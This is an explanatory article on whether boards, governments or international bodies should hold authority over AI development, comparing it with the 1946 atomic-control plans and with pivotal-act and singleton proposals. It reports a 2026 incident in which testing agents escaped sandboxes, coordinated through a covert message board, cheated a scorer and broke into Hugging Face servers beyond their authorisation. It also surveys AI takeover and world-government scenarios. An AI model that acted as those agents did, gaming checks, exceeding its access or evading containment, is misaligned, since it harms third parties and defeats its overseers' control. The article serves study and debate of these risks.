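# Institutional authority over AI development as a response to runaway AI risk

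## Technical fixes, institutions and the question of who decides

Runaway AI is an AI system, or a process of AI improving AI, that people can no longer correct or stop. Most research on preventing it looks for a technical fix, meaning a change to the AI or the software around it that is intended to make the AI safe no matter who runs it. Some people who fear runaway AI doubt that any single fix will be enough. They propose giving a company board, a government, an international body or a citizens' assembly recognised power to decide what AI people may build, who may build it and how fast. A group with that power is a directing authority. In 1946, before AI research began, governments discussed similar plans to put atomic energy under an international authority.

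### How people could lose control of an AI

An ordinary program stops when somebody closes it, but a program is harder to stop if it can copy itself to other machines or if it runs services that people cannot do without. The worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field.

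*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, describes a slow route to losing control and a sudden one. On the slow route, AGIs take over most jobs because they do them better and more cheaply, and people hand them more and more decisions until replacing them is no longer practical, even if they stop being obedient. On the sudden route, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or more intelligent, perhaps because they can program well enough to improve their own software, with each improvement speeding up the next.

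AI development could end badly even if nobody builds a hostile machine. Extra resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and a system can't reach its goals once someone has switched it off. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that an AGI pursuing its goals efficiently would tend to copy itself, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, whatever its designers intended. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an AGI would be efficient, and in 2015 the case for that assumption rested mainly on economic theory.

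### What a technical fix would have to achieve

The same survey sorts the proposed responses into three groups. Societal proposals, such as regulation, act on the people who build AI. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for example by confining it to a sealed computer. Internal constraints are features of the AGI's own design, such as a method for learning human values. External and internal constraints are technical fixes, while a directing authority is a societal proposal. The survey lists regulation among the promising measures for the medium term, but lists only internal designs for the long term. On this view, institutions mostly give engineers time to develop those designs.

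Engineers would need time to develop a lasting fix. It would have to make an AI accept correction even when correction interferes with its task, and keep accepting it once the AI is more capable than the people checking it. The fix would also have to work in situations no tester had anticipated, and people would need good grounds for believing all this before they relied on it. Even stating the right goal is difficult. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine instructed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they wanted things that were easy to supply.

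*Alignment is not enough*, an essay on who should control AGI, starts from a more modest standard. It defines "alignment" as getting an AI to do what its developers want without also pursuing things that basically nobody would want, such as gathering power so that its creators cannot turn it off. This needs no theory of human values. The essay distinguishes a solution that works on any model, however capable, from one that works only up to some level of capability, and treats the limited kind as more plausible for now. The case for a directing authority depends a good deal on that judgement. If someone found a universal fix that had no drawbacks, developers would have little reason to refuse it, and the case would be much weaker, though it would not vanish.

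### A safe design does not bind a rival

If a company publishes the limited kind of solution, its competitors still have a reason to push past the level at which the guarantee holds, because they win customers by making their models more capable. They may develop better safety methods as they go, but a firm in a hurry can easily miss a flaw, and very capable models may have no such solution. The leading company could try to resolve the problem before the others catch up, but the essay suggests that its lead might be only a few months.

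Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, build a whole scheme on this point. A local solution makes one AI safe. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They class alignment as local, along with most of the proposals in the earlier survey, and they sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs would exist:

- none, because a ban or some other obstacle prevents their creation;
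- one, which stops anybody from building another;
- many, which keep each other in check as a kind of police;
- AIs that include people, through human augmentation or a merger of some sort.

According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a local solution can become global through either an international agreement or a first AI that becomes the only power in the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Either way, somebody ends up telling every other developer what to do. Turchin and Denkenberger were pessimistic about an agreement. They thought a United Nations agency strong enough to enforce one would amount to a world government designed to contain AI, and they saw no prospect of support for it without a spectacular accident.

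### Somebody has to decide when a system is safe enough

Tests can show how an AI behaved under certain conditions, but not how much risk is acceptable or whether to stop work when a warning is ambiguous and stopping is expensive. Events in July 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show what can happen when those decisions go wrong.

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each ExploitGym task, an AI agent (a model that carries out long pieces of work on its own) must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what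 happened. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found one another through a shared store of software packages, turned it into a message board, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. Nobody gave the agents the goal of breaking into another company, but doing so looked useful for the goal they had, which is close to the pattern that Sotala and Yampolskiy had derived from theory.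 OpenAI eventually shut the agents down, so this was not runaway AI in the full sense.

The containment failed more than once. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator control of the package store in late June, and their heavy use knocked it offline on 4 July. Staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents began getting out again through a weakness nobody had known about. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

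The people in charge failed too. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself, because METR's remit did not cover the company's safeguards or response. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the message board's significance. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

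Better engineering would clearly have helped. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and it found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But some of that engineering already existed, and the company had chosen to run these tests without it. The June alarm also went off, and the people who received it let the run continue. OpenAI's remedies partly acknowledge that the problem was also about who decides. Safety, security and research staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false should now pause the activity, and the company promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting work. OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them.

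Several critics have focused on this. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that the same language could weaken the official inquiries, which by November included those of a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company chose its investigators, chose what they saw and then decided how to respond to their findings. Three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved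 in the attack, to analyse most of it, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them.

The law offered limited help. European rules require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The research model that did most of the hacking had never been on the market. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

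### An AI that obeys perfectly still obeys somebody

*Alignment is not enough* imagines that the engineering succeeds completely. A company called Onus announces an AGI guaranteed to do exactly what Onus wants. Onus answers to its shareholders, whom nobody elected to represent humanity, yet an AGI might give its owner overwhelming economic, political or military power.

The essay describes how this could go wrong even if no one has bad intentions. The head of Onus asks the AGI for treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases and gets them. Health systems are slow to use them, so the head of Onus then asks for a plan to persuade officials, including a few minor threats. Poor health turns out to be closely tied to inequality, which only governments can change, so Onus goes into politics. By the end, one person has remade much of the world, with what seemed like a good reason for each step.

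The essay doubts that the people at Onus could just wait, or ask the AGI to design a better arrangement. Companies tend to pick leaders for their single-minded pursuit of a narrow set of interests, which is poor training for holding enormous power without using it. The public would be suspicious of any plan that came from Onus and its AGI. And if a government tried to seize the AGI, Onus could probably keep it only by force or the threat of force. Much of this argument assumes that power corrupts, which is plausible but hard to measure in advance. The essay also acknowledges that the question would be less urgent if Onus had a lead of several years over other developers.

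The essay tentatively suggests an "AGI security council" of major states. Each member would hold part of a secret key, so the AGI could do nothing without unanimous consent. The council would probably approve cancer research but not military uses. It would have a better claim to decide than Onus has, but it would still leave the decision to particular actors, and the essay admits that governments acting abroad often diverge from what their own citizens want.

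### Power, authority and legitimacy

The terms power, authority and legitimacy help in comparing a company like Onus with a council like that one. Power is the ability to make others do something, whether or not they accept it. Authority is a recognised position from which a person or body gives directions that others treat as binding. Legitimacy is the right to rule.

A man who parks his lorry across a busy road has the power to stop traffic, but a police officer who raises her hand has the authority to stop it, because drivers recognise her position. If she stops cars to collect bribes, drivers may still obey, but she has no right to their obedience. Philosophers disagree about what gives a government that right, let alone a body with control over AI.

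Five questions bring out how any such arrangement works. OpenAI's handling of the June alert gives a first set of answers.

1. Who decides? On 27 June it was the staff on call, who advised letting the run continue.
2. By what right? They were employees of the company that owned the models and ran the tests.
3. What can they order? They could have called for a halt to a single run. In late July the company went much further and stopped all training and use of the research model.
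4. How do they enforce it? OpenAI controlled the machines, so it could cut network access and lock the model away. A government facing an unwilling company has no such switch, and an international body facing an unwilling state has even less to work with.
5. Who can remove them? Managers can replace the staff, and the board can replace the managers. Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into, had no say at any stage.

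## The 1946 plans for an international atomic authority

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had declared, with Britain and Canada, that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to recommend controls, and the American government needed a plan to put before it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped lead the work on the bomb, and three company executives. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

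### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started from the idea favoured by most people who had thought about the problem, a treaty banning atomic weapons and enforced by inspectors. They gave it up because much of the work that leads to atomic power also leads to a bomb. A government could get a long way towards a weapon without breaking its promise, so inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do next. Other governments would know the promise was worth little, and their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

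The practical difficulties were just as bad. A single plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and the consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. Few able people would want the job. Inspectors who did no research themselves would also fall behind the people they were watching, and they could not search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

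### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether. An Atomic Development Authority, set up under the United Nations, would do it for everyone. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. These problems were getting the raw material, turning it into material that can explode, and building the weapon. The Authority would therefore

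- own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries;
- build and operate the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives.

Governments, universities and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by adding something to make it unusable in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. The error mattered because the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors they considered safe partly because the fuel would be denatured.

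International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owner planned to do with the ore. The scheme depended on three facts about uranium: it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, rich deposits form only in special geological conditions, and in 1946 it had few other commercial uses.

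The Authority would have had great power over industry in ordinary times, but with no significant army it could have done little in a crisis. Barnard and colleagues accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country where the plant stood. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain little, because its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would also be a warning to everyone, and other governments would then have to act.

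The authority's right to give orders would have come from a charter ratified by the member states. The Security Council might have overseen it by examining its budget and conduct, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. The authority might have needed the International Court's approval to enter a suspicious site outside its normal rights of access. The consultants left the details to the people who would write the charter, and the negotiations never reached that stage.

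The consultants also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Control of raw materials had to come first, and American knowledge and plants would pass to the Authority in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the opening talks might save a well-equipped rival one year of a five-year effort. The consultants assured readers that the United States would still be well placed if the plan collapsed halfway. They thought the timetable could decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

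### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he presented his own version in a speech on 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

His most important addition was punishment for violations. He listed five offences, including illegally possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence, and he wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto such penalties. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those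 who violate their solemn agreements". He worried that a long debate would leave too little time to act, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also settled the order of disarmament. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place. The Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, as one of its earliest tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans would give up little in the early stages and could learn what the Soviet Union had, then walk away.

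He also seems to have wanted the Authority to have less control over industry. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as handing mining and refining to private companies. The speech is less definite. It puts uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" but lets the form of control vary from one deposit to another.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the votes

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put prohibition first. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws. One committee would organise exchanges of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto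 would remain. The United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, so the Americans refused to consider the plan.

The Soviet position on inspection shifted later that year. The historian David Holloway traces the change through cables in Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned that his government appeared to oppose any inspection. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov's close attention to the talks does not show that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

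At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could not put the plan into effect, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Council that the United States must destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty. He also objected that an authority with unlimited control of atomic energy could interfere without limit in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. The Council asked the commission for another report, and the talks continued into 1948. By then the United States itself was proposing to suspend the commission, and most of the commission's members supported the proposal, according to the record of the UN Security Council.

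The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Distrust or bad terms?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to stay ahead for years. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

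Inspection would have been a problem even if the negotiators had been sincere. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which would have helped anyone who wanted to bomb them. Moscow had reason to fear this, since several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

Other critics blame Baruch's terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Wallace also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even with war, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the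 columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections, but Baruch had promoted his position to the American public so heavily that he had little room to retreat. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent.

These criticisms of the terms are persuasive, but better terms probably would not have produced an agreement. The consultants' version also let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. Any timetable would have required one side to take a risk first. That side would have been the Soviet Union if disarmament came last, or the United States if it came first. The less each side trusted the other, the larger that risk looked, so the two explanations overlap a good deal. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have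 needed very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a more accommodating successor to Stalin. They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the Soviet evidence mostly supports their view.

Later history also fits this view. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

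### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them compare advanced computer chips to uranium. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so an authority could track them far more easily than data or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues developed this argument in detail and also recognised its limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. A trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also leak, and this has no close nuclear equivalent. A government that stole a bomb design still faced years of industrial work, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

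Under the 1946 plan, an unauthorised mine could serve as a warning because hardly anyone had an innocent reason to dig for uranium, but many businesses have innocent reasons to own AI chips. An authority could ban very large private data centres and treat any it found as a violation, but this would shut down a lot of lawful business. If it allowed them, its inspectors would have to judge how people were using legal equipment, which Lilienthal's group thought inspectors could not do. Some researchers think that checking compliance with an AI agreement could still work if the checks concentrated on chips.

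The American government could offer its atomic plants to the world because it controlled them. Private companies hold the lead in AI, so a government that wanted to make a similar offer would first have to buy, seize or compel those companies. The AI companies also have paying customers throughout the economy, whereas commercial atomic power was still a prospect in 1946. AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Photographs of two destroyed cities had persuaded people in 1946 in a way that the attack on Hugging Face, an alarming break-in at a software company, cannot.

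Spreading the plants around the world might not replace an army with AI either. Nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If a head start of a few months could become permanent, having equal facilities on its own soil would give a rival much less protection against a sudden seizure.

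Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison sets expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz finds it more useful, partly because failed plans serve as warnings and partly because they show governments can take radical ideas seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the consultants' idea of international control and applied it to AI, and other writers want a single international AI laboratory.

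Governments eventually settled for a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. It sets standards and inspects nuclear facilities that others own, which is closer to the system the consultants rejected than to the one they designed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a similarly limited agency may be far more feasible for superintelligence than a monopoly. The consultants' objection that inspectors who build nothing themselves soon fall behind would also apply to such an agency, and AI changes faster than nuclear technology did.

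## A small group that uses the first powerful AI to stop all others

The plans of 1946 needed the consent of governments that did not trust one another. Some AI researchers have discussed a plan that needs nobody's consent. The group that first builds a very powerful and obedient AI would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. People disagree about whether the group could have any right to use its power this way.

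### Singletons and pivotal acts

Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which controls its domain effectively and can permanently prevent threats to its supremacy. A world democracy could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. The Atomic Development Authority would have fallen well short of this definition, since it could not have stopped a host country from seizing one of its plants.

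Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton, which could solve problems that need everybody to cooperate and could limit itself to enforcing a few agreed rules. But he also counts a stable, repressive world regime as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. People have escaped bad governments through revolts and foreign invasions, and a singleton would by definition make both impossible.

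A pivotal act is a single act large enough to turn the world away from a dangerous path. In discussions of AI, it usually means forcing every other advanced project to close. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) lists some ways a group might do this with AGI. The group could hack into rivals' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware, or run mass media campaigns to get rival companies shut down by legal means. It could also demonstrate one of these abilities and threaten to use it.

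One act might not be enough. Turchin and Denkenberger counted about 200 chip factories in the world and thought that closing them might slow AI drastically, but that enough computers probably already existed to build a dangerous system. People could also rebuild what the group destroyed, so the group would have to keep watching and stopping them. A successful pivotal act would therefore tend to turn the group into something close to a singleton, at least over AI.

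### Soares's case for acting without permission

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once planned to build the first safe superintelligence itself. In 2022 Nate Soares, who led the institute, answered the objection that so few people should not have so much control over everyone's future. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI, but he sees none, so he thinks the job falls to whoever happens to be closest when the danger comes. He also doubts that a committee would do it well, judging by how committee-run institutions work today.

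The UN commission of 1946 approved a plan that never took effect, more because two governments wanted incompatible things than because committees decide badly. It therefore supports his argument less than it seems to. A small group acting alone would face governments just as far apart, and would have given all of them a reason to fear it.

Soares agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He wants the group to end the immediate danger and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. To show what is at stake, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans could have fixed their morals in place forever. Once the danger is over, he argues, people could take as long as they liked to work out a good process.

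He expects the group to give up its power mostly because of the people who would be in it. He thinks anyone able to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to see why they should give the power up. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying not to leave their own mark on the future. That is weak evidence, because none of them had such power when they formed those views. The group might also be a company or an army rather than a circle of alignment researchers, and nobody could remove it if it decided to keep its power.

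Soares's argument depends heavily on how bad the alternative is. He thinks the most likely outcome by far is that developers fail to align AGI and humanity dies. Compared with extinction, almost any group of well-meaning people looks acceptable. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that institutions might still cope with it, has much less reason to accept the bargain.

### How the plan could backfire before anyone carries it out

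Critch had made the opposite case that April. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one careful project succeeds while the world lets the others carry on, one of those will probably build something unsafe. But he doesn't think the careful project should therefore sabotage the others. He argues that well before a company has AGI, it will have other abilities that it can show to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company need not do everything itself at the last minute.

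Critch argues that merely intending a pivotal act would do much of the damage. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop wanting to work with them. As the staff grew, colleagues who hardly knew one another would begin to doubt that everyone would go through with it. If the team got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before anybody could interfere, just when they most needed to check their work. People who left would tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies, afraid for their property and even their physical safety, would race harder and take more risks.

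Using the first powerful AI to stop all others would also give an enormous, invasive job to an AGI that might be deceiving its makers. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the prospect of taking over the world with the first AI gives people a motive to build AI as a weapon.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escapes onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could change the world's course through many separate acts, which would require more coordination but carry less extreme risk.

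A reader of the first post replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The reader argued that people who favour pivotal acts often see the same drawbacks but do not expect anyone to persuade the UN, or a similar body, to act. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether institutions will act, and events in 2026 support Critch to some extent. The attack on Hugging Face led to several official inquiries within months. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd once one grasps the stakes. But calls for restraint may not produce it, and Soares doubted whether anyone else would act in time.

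### Ten careful groups and one mistake

Even if every group able to carry out a pivotal act is careful and well-meaning, there is still the problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take a drastic step on their own, the step happens if any one of them thinks it is a good idea. The group most optimistic about the step therefore makes the decision, and that group is more likely than the others to be wrong.

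If ten groups each carefully study a drastic act that would in fact do harm, each might still have a 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one of them acts is about 40%. With 20 such groups, that chance would be about 64%.

Real groups would not judge independently, because they read the same papers, hire from the same places and may ask the same AI models for advice. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all ten would make the same mistakes, and the chance of the harmful act would drop back to 5%. Their errors would probably be only partly correlated. If half of each group's 5% came from a shared mistake, such as a flawed safety test they all rely on, the chance that at least one group acts would be about 25%.

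Correlation between the groups' errors makes the harmful act less likely, but it also makes it less effective for the groups to consult one another and act only if most of them agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about three in a million. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 5%, because whenever one group is wrong, all ten are.

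Requiring everyone to agree can also block good proposals. *Alignment is not enough* proposes an "AGI security council" that could act only with unanimous consent. If it had ten members, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, at least one would block it about 40% of the time. That may be tolerable when the proposal is to wreck other countries' computers, but it would be dangerous if the council needed a unanimous vote to call an urgent halt.

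### A world government nobody planned

The first AGI project might end up in charge without intending a pivotal act. In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that such a project could become a de facto world government.

The argument assumes that alignment is achievable. The project has to choose what its AGI will be loyal to, and the most obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board final authority over it. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would have capabilities nobody else could match. It might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and block rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. The board would give power back only if it chose to, for instance by releasing the model to everyone.

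All this depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The explosion would have to be too fast for others to respond and last long enough for the lead to become enormous. It would also have to happen mostly inside the project, because chipmakers and other outsiders could withhold their help. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the evidence does not rule this out. They describe their note as work in progress and acknowledge that competitors might soon catch up and that governments might cope with AGI without much difficulty.

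Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said that Claude already wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). This is some evidence that AI can speed up AI development, but it does not show that one company can get far ahead of the others, whose models also write code. The leading company has also changed before. Turchin and Denkenberger once thought Google might be a year or two ahead of its competitors, yet by November 2026 many people in the industry saw Anthropic as the leader.

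MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely to rule the world, because its government has far more force and can take the company over. Other countries might restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or cutting off parts for chipmaking. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, particularly if it included the whole chip supply chain. They still think the prospect of a world government strengthens the case for such a consortium, because its members could oppose a turn to authoritarianism.

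They support this with a rough calculation. If each of four leaders has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses, and a takeover would require all four to go along, the chance is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. As with the ten groups, this assumes that the chances are independent. Allied democracies often go through the same economic crises and political fashions, so four of them could turn authoritarian together.

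Rather than wait, countries left outside the project might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project's facilities. Critch expected much the same reaction from rival companies, but states could also use military force. MacAskill and Hadshar propose promising outsiders large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Such guarantees would be hard to believe, because the project would be strong enough to break them.

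### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Soares and MacAskill both picture people deciding what the AI does, at least at first. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered putting the AI itself in charge in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The singularity is the point at which superintelligence would make technological change too fast for people to follow.

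Goertzel thinks nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage with it, and that regulators are too slow to keep watch. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that is reliably good either. He believes a more limited machine would be easier to build and could protect people while they worked on that problem. It would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots. Its designers would program it to

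- leave its own goals alone and not raise its intelligence quickly;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest it has misread its goals;
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

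The rule about majorities is the closest the design comes to public consent, but the machine itself would judge what the majority would think, and nobody could remove the machine. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after it starts running, when it is too late to undo the mistake. His entire reply is "Oops." Even after 200 years, control would pass to another machine.

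Goertzel concedes that setting up the AI Nanny would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He admits that its builders might add a secret override to make it obey only them, and thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He calls the idea odious, but compares it to government, which he finds odious but necessary.

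Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that the AI Nanny would be easier to build. They suggested that making one safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence safe, according to the online entry *nanny ai*. If they are right, the proposal loses its main advantage.

Goertzel also answered the worry that any AI would seek power. He argued that the reasoning behind it applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the AI Nanny would have no such rivals. OpenAI's agents weaken this answer, because they attacked Hugging Face to get help with their tasks even though no competitor forced them to. Goertzel was also assuming a machine with explicitly written goals, and he accepted that the job might be harder if designers poorly understood how their system worked. Today's leading models are much closer to that case.

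In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin objects that Goertzel's machine would still be superintelligent and difficult to control. He explores a global surveillance state run with narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks. That might be technically safer, but someone would have to direct the AI, and whoever did would control a worldwide police force.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

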